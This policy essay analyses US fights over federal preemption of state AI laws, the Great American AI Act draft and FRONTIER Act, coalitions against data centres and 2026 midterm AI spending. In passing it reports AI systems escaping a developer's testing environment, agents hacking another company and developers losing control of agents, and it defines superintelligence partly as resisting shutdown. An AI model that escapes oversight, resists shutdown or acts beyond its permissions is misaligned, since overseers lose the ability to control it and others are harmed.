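How much advocates give up by accepting preemption depends on what the states could otherwise do. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, Trump tried to discourage such laws himself. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He signed the executive order on state AI laws on 11 December (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Besides threatening broadband money and creating the task force to sue states, the order told the Commerce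 Department to list "onerous" state laws. Lennett reports that the order also sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws.

The administration intervened directly in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed HB 286. The bill would have required technology companies to disclose more about how they would protect consumers. Fiefia told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that the White House sent a one-line memo opposing the bill as "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda. The White House gave no further explanation, and the bill never came to a vote. An unnamed White House official replied that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not comment on the memo.

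Other Republicans were less deterred. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator, told NPR that the federal government took too long and that "we're going to continue doing what we're doing". Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, liked the idea of strong federal legislation but wanted states to keep their powers until it existed.

The memo had no legal force. It presumably worked in Utah because Republicans control the legislature and had reason to stay on good terms with the president. Democratic-controlled Illinois passed its audit law several months after the executive order. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats won full control of six more states and raised their total to 30 governorships. The White House will probably have less influence in those states, so the power to pass state laws is worth more to advocates now than when Ball and Leicht proposed giving some of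 it up.

### The June draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. On 4 June 2026, after agreeing on a text, he and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and asked for comments. Most of the argument over its terms therefore took place in public.

The draft's federal provisions went further than the law Ball had suggested. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a firm legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. The Center would have licensed private auditors and reviewed their reports. That part of the law would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

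For the same three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft exempted general laws, the right to sue under common law, and rules about how people deploy or use AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Some commentators concluded that the draft would displace only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

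Bullock thought a court would read the phrase more broadly. No existing preemption law uses "specifically regulating", but judges interpreting similar phrases have considered a state law's effect, not just its wording. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots would be preempted if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

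Bullock expected the draft to override Colorado's rewritten AI law and part of a Texas law against developing AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden some child safety laws. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would override a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock said that trading such laws for a bill with no child safety provisions made no political sense. He wanted Congress to override state rules on a subject only if it replaced them with strong federal rules on the same subject. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if its sponsors could show that it did this.

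Many groups rejected the June text outright. ARI's Brad Carson said that tying state legislators' hands would be "a generational mistake", and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, called any such attempt unacceptable (both quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, did not think the draft's federal rules justified stopping states from making their own (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption*, 2026).

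The draft also had opponents in both parties. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

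### What changed in July

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, kept the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The table compares the two texts.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in annual revenue; safety plans only above $500 million | Above 10^26 operations, with no minimum revenue; safety plans above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
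| Audits | Licensed auditors check both compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audits, with no licence needed; licensed assessors judge adequacy at the very largest developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Emergency shutdown orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal law | None |
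| Money authorised | $100 million a year for three years | None for the new office |
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |

The clause overriding state laws in the bill's July text, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has no expiry date, and ARI objected that it would constrain the states permanently. Accounts of the bill sometimes say that the override lasts three years, which was true of the June draft.

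The dates in the July text also support ARI's complaint that state laws would lapse before their federal replacements were ready. The bill would override state laws from the day it became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a safety plan, and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. The rules for licensing assessors would also be due in 180 days, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. The very largest developers would have a year from that first licence to hire an assessor, whose first report could take another six months. Even if officials met every deadline and licensed someone at once, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

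The override is narrower than June's, but parts of it still reach beyond frontier AI. One clause covers reports to states about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill counts anyone who builds or trains a model as a developer. But the federal reporting duty applies only to models above the computing threshold. A state might therefore lose the power to require accident reports from the developer of a small medical model, even though no federal rule would require them. ARI warned of this risk to patients and consumers.

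Some stronger state laws would probably survive, though. The clause does not mention a duty to take reasonable care or a requirement that companies be able to shut down their models, both of which were in SB 1047. But it bars states from requiring outside certification or approval before a model is released. Of the measures recommended to Newsom in November, the mandatory tests by licensed auditors and the 48-hour reporting deadline would therefore be at risk, while emergency shutdown orders might survive.

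The July bill would give advocates some things that no state has given them. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is harmed, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face that fell outside SB 53. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and it no longer counts the failure of a model's safeguards as an incident, as the June draft did. Officials could also raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if more efficient training let companies build dangerous models with less computing power.

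The bill's emergency procedure would be the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The bill would prevent officials from using export controls this way again if they gave imminent catastrophe as their reason. Companies would gain a hearing and a right to see the evidence, but the public would depend more heavily on the Commerce Secretary, who alone could issue an order.

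Several critics of the June draft changed their minds. Bullock had judged the draft "net-negative as written". Within a week of the bill's introduction, he praised it in the collection of quotations from Lori Trahan's office, though he still wanted some flaws fixed and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Leicht called it "a good bill—actually worth going for, I think". He expected outside assessment to give the government expertise quickly and to show it how AI companies use their models internally. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now said the bill wasn't perfect but was the strongest federal one so far.

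The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, also praised the bill and asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. ARI shared this concern but did not endorse the bill. It objected that AI companies would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a risky model outweighed the danger.

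Trahan's office did not quote MIRI, PauseAI or ControlAI among the bill's supporters. This does not show that they opposed the bill, since the office was collecting praise. ControlAI would find it awkward to endorse a bill that would not prohibit superintelligence. The shutdown power is closer to what PauseAI and MIRI want, but it is temporary and covers only the models of the developer named in the order.

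### Federal capacity against future state laws

Bullock's argument for a federal law is strongest for problems that states cannot handle. When the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 without such a law, officials were caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes, and the company had no chance to be heard. Bullock expects the security agencies to keep handling dangers this way, case by case, unless Congress gives them a better procedure. Even if the Commerce Department at first misused the powers a federal law gave it, a later, more worried administration could still use them.

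But Bullock also thought the June draft's greatest drawback was that it would block state laws nobody had written yet. He described the California, New York and Illinois laws as foundations for later ones, and expected states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. California's proposals for January are an early example. Congress acts so rarely that its first framework might stay in place long after advances in AI had made it outdated.

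The July bill would displace less state law, but it would also provide less federal capacity, because it authorised no money for the office that would run the system. Companies would pay for compliance audits by auditors who need no licence, a fault Bullock also found in Illinois's law. But the licensed assessors for the very largest developers would be an improvement on anything a state now has.

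Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose Congress passed the July bill in mid-2027. Safety plans would be due in mid-2028, and the first report from a licensed assessor might come in mid-2029. If a crisis came in 2028, the country would have given up state duties already in force for federal ones that had barely begun. By 2031, it would have a federal office with several years of experience and better information than any state could collect. So people with very short timelines should be especially reluctant to give up state laws that already apply, unless the federal law keeps those laws in force until its own duties start.

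### The November rewrite

After the election, Trahan began revising the bill again. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

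Under floor preemption, a state could add a shorter deadline or a stricter audit to the federal requirements at any time, so advocates would no longer have to choose between federal capacity and future state laws. But there would be no single national standard, which some Republicans had argued for and which was companies' reason for accepting a federal law.

Each offer since autumn 2025 would override a narrower range of state laws than the one before. Leicht proposed overriding state laws on several subjects, the June draft would have overridden most laws on AI development, and the July bill covered three topics, though without a time limit. The rewrite would not override any stricter state law. Advocates who turned down the early terms have therefore seen better ones, and the July bill's federal rules were much stronger than a national copy of SB 53.

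It is hard to say how much their refusal contributed to it. Bullock's essay on the June draft is a useful test of engagement because he asked for specific changes: narrower preemption, protection for employees who report serious dangers that break no law, and a clear power to act when a company ignores its auditor. Trahan's office had indicated that it might make the last two changes. In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption. They removed the whistleblower section, perhaps because they were keeping only the Commerce Department's parts of the draft. Companies would have to answer their assessors in writing, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice.

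The only request the sponsors fully granted was thus one that many others had also made, including groups that refused to support the draft. Open opposition probably gave the sponsors a reason to seek more support, and they learned from detailed criticism how to get it. The July text doesn't show which mattered more.

Events outside the negotiations also influenced the bill. In the statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment as a reason to act. But the emergency power takes up about 16 pages of a text dated 22 July, so the sponsors had probably been working on it before then, and the trouble over Fable 5 in June more likely prompted it. As for floor preemption, unions and advocacy groups had opposed a federal ceiling since at least the spring, but Trahan dropped it only after Democrats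 had won the House.

Advocates seem to have lost little by refusing the June draft, because they probably could not have got it passed. Neither party's leaders backed it, and the White House was pursuing a different package. In the autumn, senators did not think even a much milder bill could pass through the ordinary legislative process before the election.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce, and it was still not law in early December. If it lapses with this Congress, Trahan can introduce her own version in a House with a Democratic majority. In the Senate, she would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. The president would then have to sign it, but he wants to override state laws, and her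 version would leave most of them in force.

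## Allies who oppose AI for other reasons

Trahan's rewrite, like any stronger bill, would need votes from legislators whose main worry isn't catastrophe. It isn't most voters' main worry either. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group of a 2025 poll. People worry more about jobs, surveillance, their children and data centres planned near their towns. AI safety advocates can look for allies among these people, but the risks depend a good deal on the kind of alliance.

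### Three kinds of alliance

The simplest alliance has a single demand. Its members oppose the same bill or sign the same letter for their own reasons, and have no obligations to each other afterwards.

In a trade, a group supports something it cares little about in return for help with something it wants. Ball and Leicht's proposal to exchange state laws for federal safety rules was a trade. Groups that agree on almost nothing can trade, but each has to trust the other to deliver.

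Other alliances form around a word that their members define differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these conflationary alliances. As *Conflationary Alliances* explains, people with different notions of justice can still fight together for "justice", and the same may be true of "safety" and "alignment". Such an alliance can grow quickly because nobody has to give anything up to join. But its members have a reason to keep the word vague, since defining it will probably drive some of them away.

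In a declaration published in March 2026, Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups agreed on 34 principles for AI, grouped under themes such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026)). A union may take "keeping humans in charge" to mean that people keep their jobs, a church may take it to mean respect for human dignity, and a safety advocate may take it to mean that a model obeys an order to shut down. The declaration was useful evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines, but a legislator turning it into a bill would have to choose among these meanings.

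### How the ban on state AI laws lost by 99 to 1

The Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 tested both of the other kinds. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes Republican governors and state senators speaking out against the ban in the last few days. Child-safety groups and AI safety groups, including Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI, also opposed it. These opponents had little else in common.

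On the Sunday before the vote, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn made a deal with Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the ban. The ban would last five years instead of ten and would not apply to child safety or the use of performers' likenesses. Blackburn also hoped the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the new text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. By late Monday she had abandoned the deal and joined an amendment to remove the ban. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment too.

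The trade collapsed in about a day because Blackburn came to doubt that she would get what Cruz had offered. The alliance that shared a single demand held. Safety advocates contributed lawyers who could analyze a new text overnight, and Bannon contributed influence over Republicans, which the advocates lacked.

Transformer doubts this was a victory for AI safety, because Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban on state AI laws if it exempted those protecting children and performers. It thinks a ban covering only rules on extreme risks, like those in SB 1047, would probably have passed. Unions and many other groups opposed the June 2026 draft, even though it was aimed mainly at state laws on frontier AI. Their opposition is only weak evidence against Transformer's view, since the draft never came to a vote and critics feared courts would read it broadly.

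### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

Opponents of the ban only had to agree that it was worse than doing nothing. As Leicht points out, child-safety groups and unions readily opposed it because it threatened the policies each of them favoured. Passing a specific federal law is harder, because allies have to settle on one text and care about it enough to give up other things for it. A union, for example, has little reason to work for a bill on engineered pandemics when it could support one that protects jobs.

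Congress makes this harder still. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so opponents can stop it at any of these stages. If each stage had an independent 60% chance of success, the bill would become law only 22% of the time.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news report, notes that access to a few legislators can be enough to stop or weaken a bill. This favoured safety advocates in 2025, when they were defending state laws, but it favours the industry now that advocates want a federal law.

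### The case for a broad coalition

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for laws that different camps could support for their own reasons. They wrote about a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who want action on harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and miserable conditions for data workers. Ethicists accused doomers of hype that distracted from these harms, and doomers dismissed the harms as trivial. Arnold and Toner thought the feud was clearing the way for industry lobbyists.

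They proposed that both camps support more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure what models can do, outside audits, public tracking of incidents, compulsory disclosure and clear liability for harm. For example, the government could require outside certification for some of the AI it buys and set up a board to oversee AI auditors, like the one for auditors of public companies.

Most of this has held up. Disclosure and incident reports became the core of the California and New York laws, and Illinois added audits. Liability now has supporters in both parties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. But the same word can cover quite different laws. An audit for discrimination in hiring and an audit for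 loss of control examine different systems and need different experts, so a legislature could satisfy one camp without helping the other.

Transformer's essay on "normies" argues that advocates need ordinary people as well as other experts. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence. He argued that Congress will do something about AI, and that the constituencies that organise will decide what it does. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction, but thinks advocates have to take "side roads" through people's worries about their kids and about data centres.

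Humans First is seeking allies on both the left and the right. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. The group announced protests against data centres in more than a dozen cities. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a protest the group held with a local organiser named Spaziani, who learned that day that Kremer had helped organise the events of 6 January 2021. Spaziani steered reporters back to the data centre, and joked that CoreWeave, the company behind it, had done an amazing job of bringing people together.

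The group has also drawn criticism from the right. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien accused it of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to set up its protests. Kremer's past is a liability with the left, as McCoy's side of the organisation is with the right. The group can probably survive these liabilities while it is protesting against a building, but that would be harder if the two sides had to negotiate a bill together.

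### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposed building a popular movement at all. He wrote it two weeks before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he saw the book's publicity campaign as part of a push for such a movement.

He expected more popular causes to gradually take over the movement because they are easier to understand and act on. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn crowds, so organisers would have to recruit people by appealing to their concerns about jobs and the environment, and to their dislike of technology companies. Once those causes dominated, politicians could please the movement with laws that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

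Leicht also thought that a movement could not change its demands as the technology changed, because members commit to specific demands and often see a change as betrayal. A movement built on pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would by then have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Leaders would find it hard to justify a change because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone can count road deaths. His example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one demand but could not carry them over to another.

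His last main worry was that support would look manufactured. Politicians who see 5,000 protesters care less about those protesters' votes than about what the turnout shows about the wider public, and it shows very little if wealthy donors recruited the crowd. Opponents could then dismiss even spontaneous support for AI rules as paid for by donors. Leicht thinks the campaign against the 2025 ban worked because senators believed the public anger was real.

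He prefers small groups that speak for a real constituency on a narrow issue. Encode, for example, is a youth organisation that worked against AI-generated images of child abuse. Unions could do the same on labour issues, and artists on copyright.

The objection about changing demands applies more strongly to technical thresholds than to a ban on superintelligence. The ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar defines superintelligence partly by what it can do, such as speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already done the second of these in July, when they hacked another company. The criteria won't go out of date as quickly as a computing threshold, though lawyers would argue about them.

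The Daily Wire article made a charge of manufactured support, but it accused Humans First of being secretly left-wing, while Leicht had worried about safety donors. Voters overwhelmingly supported opposition to data centres in November, and the article doesn't seem to have discredited it. That opposition grew largely without safety advocates, which makes it more credible but leaves them with little control over its direction.

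### A forecast and an election

In October 2025 Leicht predicted that AI safety advocates would become marginal whether or not they built a movement. Leicht expected voters to care about other harms, and expected Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to scare congressional offices away from safety groups. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.

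He expected these two trends to reinforce each other. Although no fund could stop a popular child-safety bill, one could get legislators to remove the clause voters cared about least, which would probably be the one on frontier AI. Child-safety groups would have little reason to risk their bill to save that clause. They might also conclude that safety advocates attracted rich enemies, and stop inviting the advocates to meetings.

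NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Brad Carson of ARI co-founded Public First, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so some of the money opposing Leading the Future also came from the AI industry.

The table shows some notable races, using figures from NDTV Profit and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance is another group critical of AI.

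| Race | Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, New York, Democratic primary | Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act | Leading the Future: $8 million against; Public First: $15 million for | Lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future: over $4.1 million for | Lost |
| House, Montana | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
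| House, California | Jimmy Gomez, Democrat | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
| House, California | Scott Wiener, Democrat, author of SB 53 | Public First: for | Won |
| House, Colorado | Manny Rutinel, Democrat, architect of the state's AI law | Public First: for | Won |
| Governor, Florida | Byron Donalds, Republican | Leading the Future: over $2 million for | Won |

Bores's defeat in June was the result Leicht had feared, but it is weak evidence that Leading the Future's spending worked, because the field was crowded and Public First spent more. Early in 2026, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had expected Bores to lose because of the crowded field and Leading the Future to get the credit anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) soon after the primary that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success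 or a failure.

The victory also lost Leading the Future two donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given it $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after many of his employees objected. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said he would not give any more.

Leading the Future then avoided close races. Sledge (2026) examined campaign finance records for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an article in The Intercept, and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

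The success rates of Leading the Future and Public First are misleading. Of the 48 candidates for Congress whom Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without its help. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI funds lost nine of the first twelve close races to be decided. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency, so these losses show less about AI spending than they seem to.

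Some winners also took positions that Leading the Future might not have wanted. Donalds supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails and said that AI might cure cancer but could also destroy our kids.

Polls seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

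The different questions probably explain most of the gap, since a voter can call several issues major but rank only one first. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and that Republicans still voted mostly for their own party. So for most people, AI was one more reason to vote the way they were already leaning. That can decide a close election, but it doesn't mean voters will punish a senator for voting against a particular bill on model testing.

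Politicians seem to have taken the results as a warning anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that several Democrats described their victory as a mandate to act against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

Politicians still seem to care about frontier safety, judging by their proposals since then. Crowell & Moring report that Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI. Ro Khanna, who once urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of this kind of self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. The bill would include criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to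 report any loss of control over an AI agent. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

Leicht was therefore right that public concern would grow fastest around other issues and that industry would spend money to oppose safety advocates, but so far this has not marginalized them as he predicted. Leading the Future was less frightening than he expected, and the incidents of 2026 gave legislators their own reasons to worry about frontier AI.

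His prediction about clauses disappearing from larger bills remains untested, because Congress hasn't passed such a bill, but one early sign supports it. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would, among other things, address the popular concern about data centres by protecting electricity customers from their costs. The proposals on superintelligence and self-improvement are much further from becoming law.

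In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected Congress to have a short chance to legislate between January 2027 and around the end of that year, when presidential candidates would rather campaign on AI than compromise. He advised advocates to build frontier safety into popular measures instead of attaching it as an extra. For example, a child-safety law could require developers to test whether their models deceive or flatter users. Legislators could not easily delete the tests, because the law would rely on them to protect children. Arnold and Toner had suggested something similar, so the two sides of the argument over coalitions disagree more about whether to march than about legislation.

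### Would stopping data centres make AI safer?

Data centres are the hardest case because their opponents would be strong allies, but the cause is only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. In October 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national halt to building them. Its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea out of hand. By the following August, New York had suspended permits for the largest data centres for a year, and Texas had frozen new grid connections for them until it finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

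People oppose data centres for many reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, of whom 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. Safety advocates who join an alliance against data centres would be a small minority within it.

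In Congress, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers in March 2026. According to Brookings, it would last until Congress passed comprehensive legislation to ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people". In the Sanders office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez mentioned surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, then called for a framework to address the "existential harm" of AI. A safety advocate would take that phrase to mean extinction, but many of the bill's supporters would not. The allies agree on when to stop building, but they could disagree badly about what conditions would be enough to resume.

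A moratorium could reduce catastrophic risk by slowing AI down. For a rough estimate with invented numbers, suppose the computing power available for AI grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive, a twelvefold improvement overall. If a freeze stopped all growth in computing power, only the threefold improvement would remain. Measured in doublings, that is log 3 / log 12, or 44% of a normal year's progress, so a one-year freeze would delay AI by six to seven months. If methods instead improved sixfold a year, the delay would be about five months.

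A real moratorium could fall well short of this, because it would stop new data centres but leave the existing ones running. Companies could put newer chips in them, or build abroad. Large data centres also take a long time to build, so a moratorium passed in 2027 would do little about dangerous AI that arrived in 2028. But companies use computing power to test new methods, so a long freeze might slow the development of those methods too.

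Local bans do even less. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis, and cites this as a reason for a federal moratorium. Cancelling a project is a complete success for someone who lives next to the site, but it does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction if the same chips run somewhere else.

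A better argument for joining is that a moratorium gives its supporters bargaining power. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage people have to force democratic control over AI, not the end goal. AI companies badly want to build, so they might accept safety laws they would otherwise fight if that let them resume. The argument doesn't depend on how much a moratorium slows AI.

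But that power belongs to whoever can lift the moratorium. A county board can trade its permission for cheaper electricity or a new school, and has no particular reason to ask for audits of frontier models. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is better in this respect because it ties construction to a federal law on AI. But its wording is loose enough that Congress could satisfy it with a law that hardly mentions catastrophic risk. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support in Congress, where members of both parties worry about falling behind China.

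Advocates disagree about whether to join campaigns against data centres. ControlAI refuses because a moratorium would leave companies free to build superintelligence. Others who oppose joining fear that legislators will come to see AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause, and that advocates will lose credibility if they repeat weak arguments about water. Sherman wants the movement to run "full speed ahead" towards people who are worried about data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who managed Republican campaigns before leading the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices.

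One November result suggests that opposition to data centres can help elect politicians who also want to limit AI development. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a House seat after centring his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also calling for a pause in AI development. In Texas, the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centre construction, but this would not limit what companies may build inside the data centres they already have.

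### When some of the allies start to negotiate

AI companies have begun to respond to the most common complaints. In the autumn Anthropic promised millions of dollars to towns that host its data centres, and OpenAI said that developers should publish their water and energy use and pay for grid improvements. Some environmentalists wanted to negotiate over such terms, which split their movement in November 2026, according to Willson's *‘Backroom conversations’ derail data center group*.

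That summer the Rockefeller Foundation, a large funder of climate work, had launched private talks called the Responsible Data Center Collaborative. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia took part, as did the Sierra Club, a prominent US environmental group. They hoped to agree on a "national compact" under which data centres would run on clean energy, create good jobs and benefit local economies.

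More than 100 smaller groups demanded that the funders end the talks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which is large and wealthy, threatened to leave unless more community groups could take part. The organisers called off that week's meeting. The Sierra Club replied that it was in the talks to defend communities' right to decide whether projects get built, and agreed that more communities should be included.

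Some critics wanted to take part in the talks, while others wanted to stop them. Rania Masri of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network said she began organising to dismantle the forum as soon as she was invited. LaTricea Adams, who has fought the data centres that Elon Musk's company is building around Memphis, attended a meeting and felt "blindsided" to find technology companies there. She thought the focus on clean energy had little to do with Memphis, where the data centres run on gas turbines close to people's homes.

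These groups had worked well together while they were all opposing a building, which didn't require them to agree on who could speak for the others or what terms would be good enough. They split over those two questions. The dispute was also awkward because the critics were confronting the Rockefeller Foundation and its partners, which have funded several of the large environmental groups and are among the movement's main funders.

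Leicht had advised AI safety advocates to begin their own negotiations over state laws in private, and the collaborative is an example of how allies react when they find out. The compact's stated aims don't include catastrophic risk. If the companies and the larger environmental groups agreed on power, water and jobs, many people would have less reason to oppose data centres, and advocates who had relied on that opposition would have gained nothing on frontier safety.

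## AI companies as allies

Anthropic, one of the companies in those private talks about data centres, is also the frontier developer that has most often sided with AI safety advocates in public. It has presented itself as the safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Any alliance with Anthropic or its rivals is still awkward, because a strong law would restrain the companies whose help the advocates want.

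### What companies can offer

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. The public learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only after California's attorney general subpoenaed the company. A friendly company might volunteer such facts, and its engineers can tell a legislator whether a proposed test or shutdown mechanism would work.

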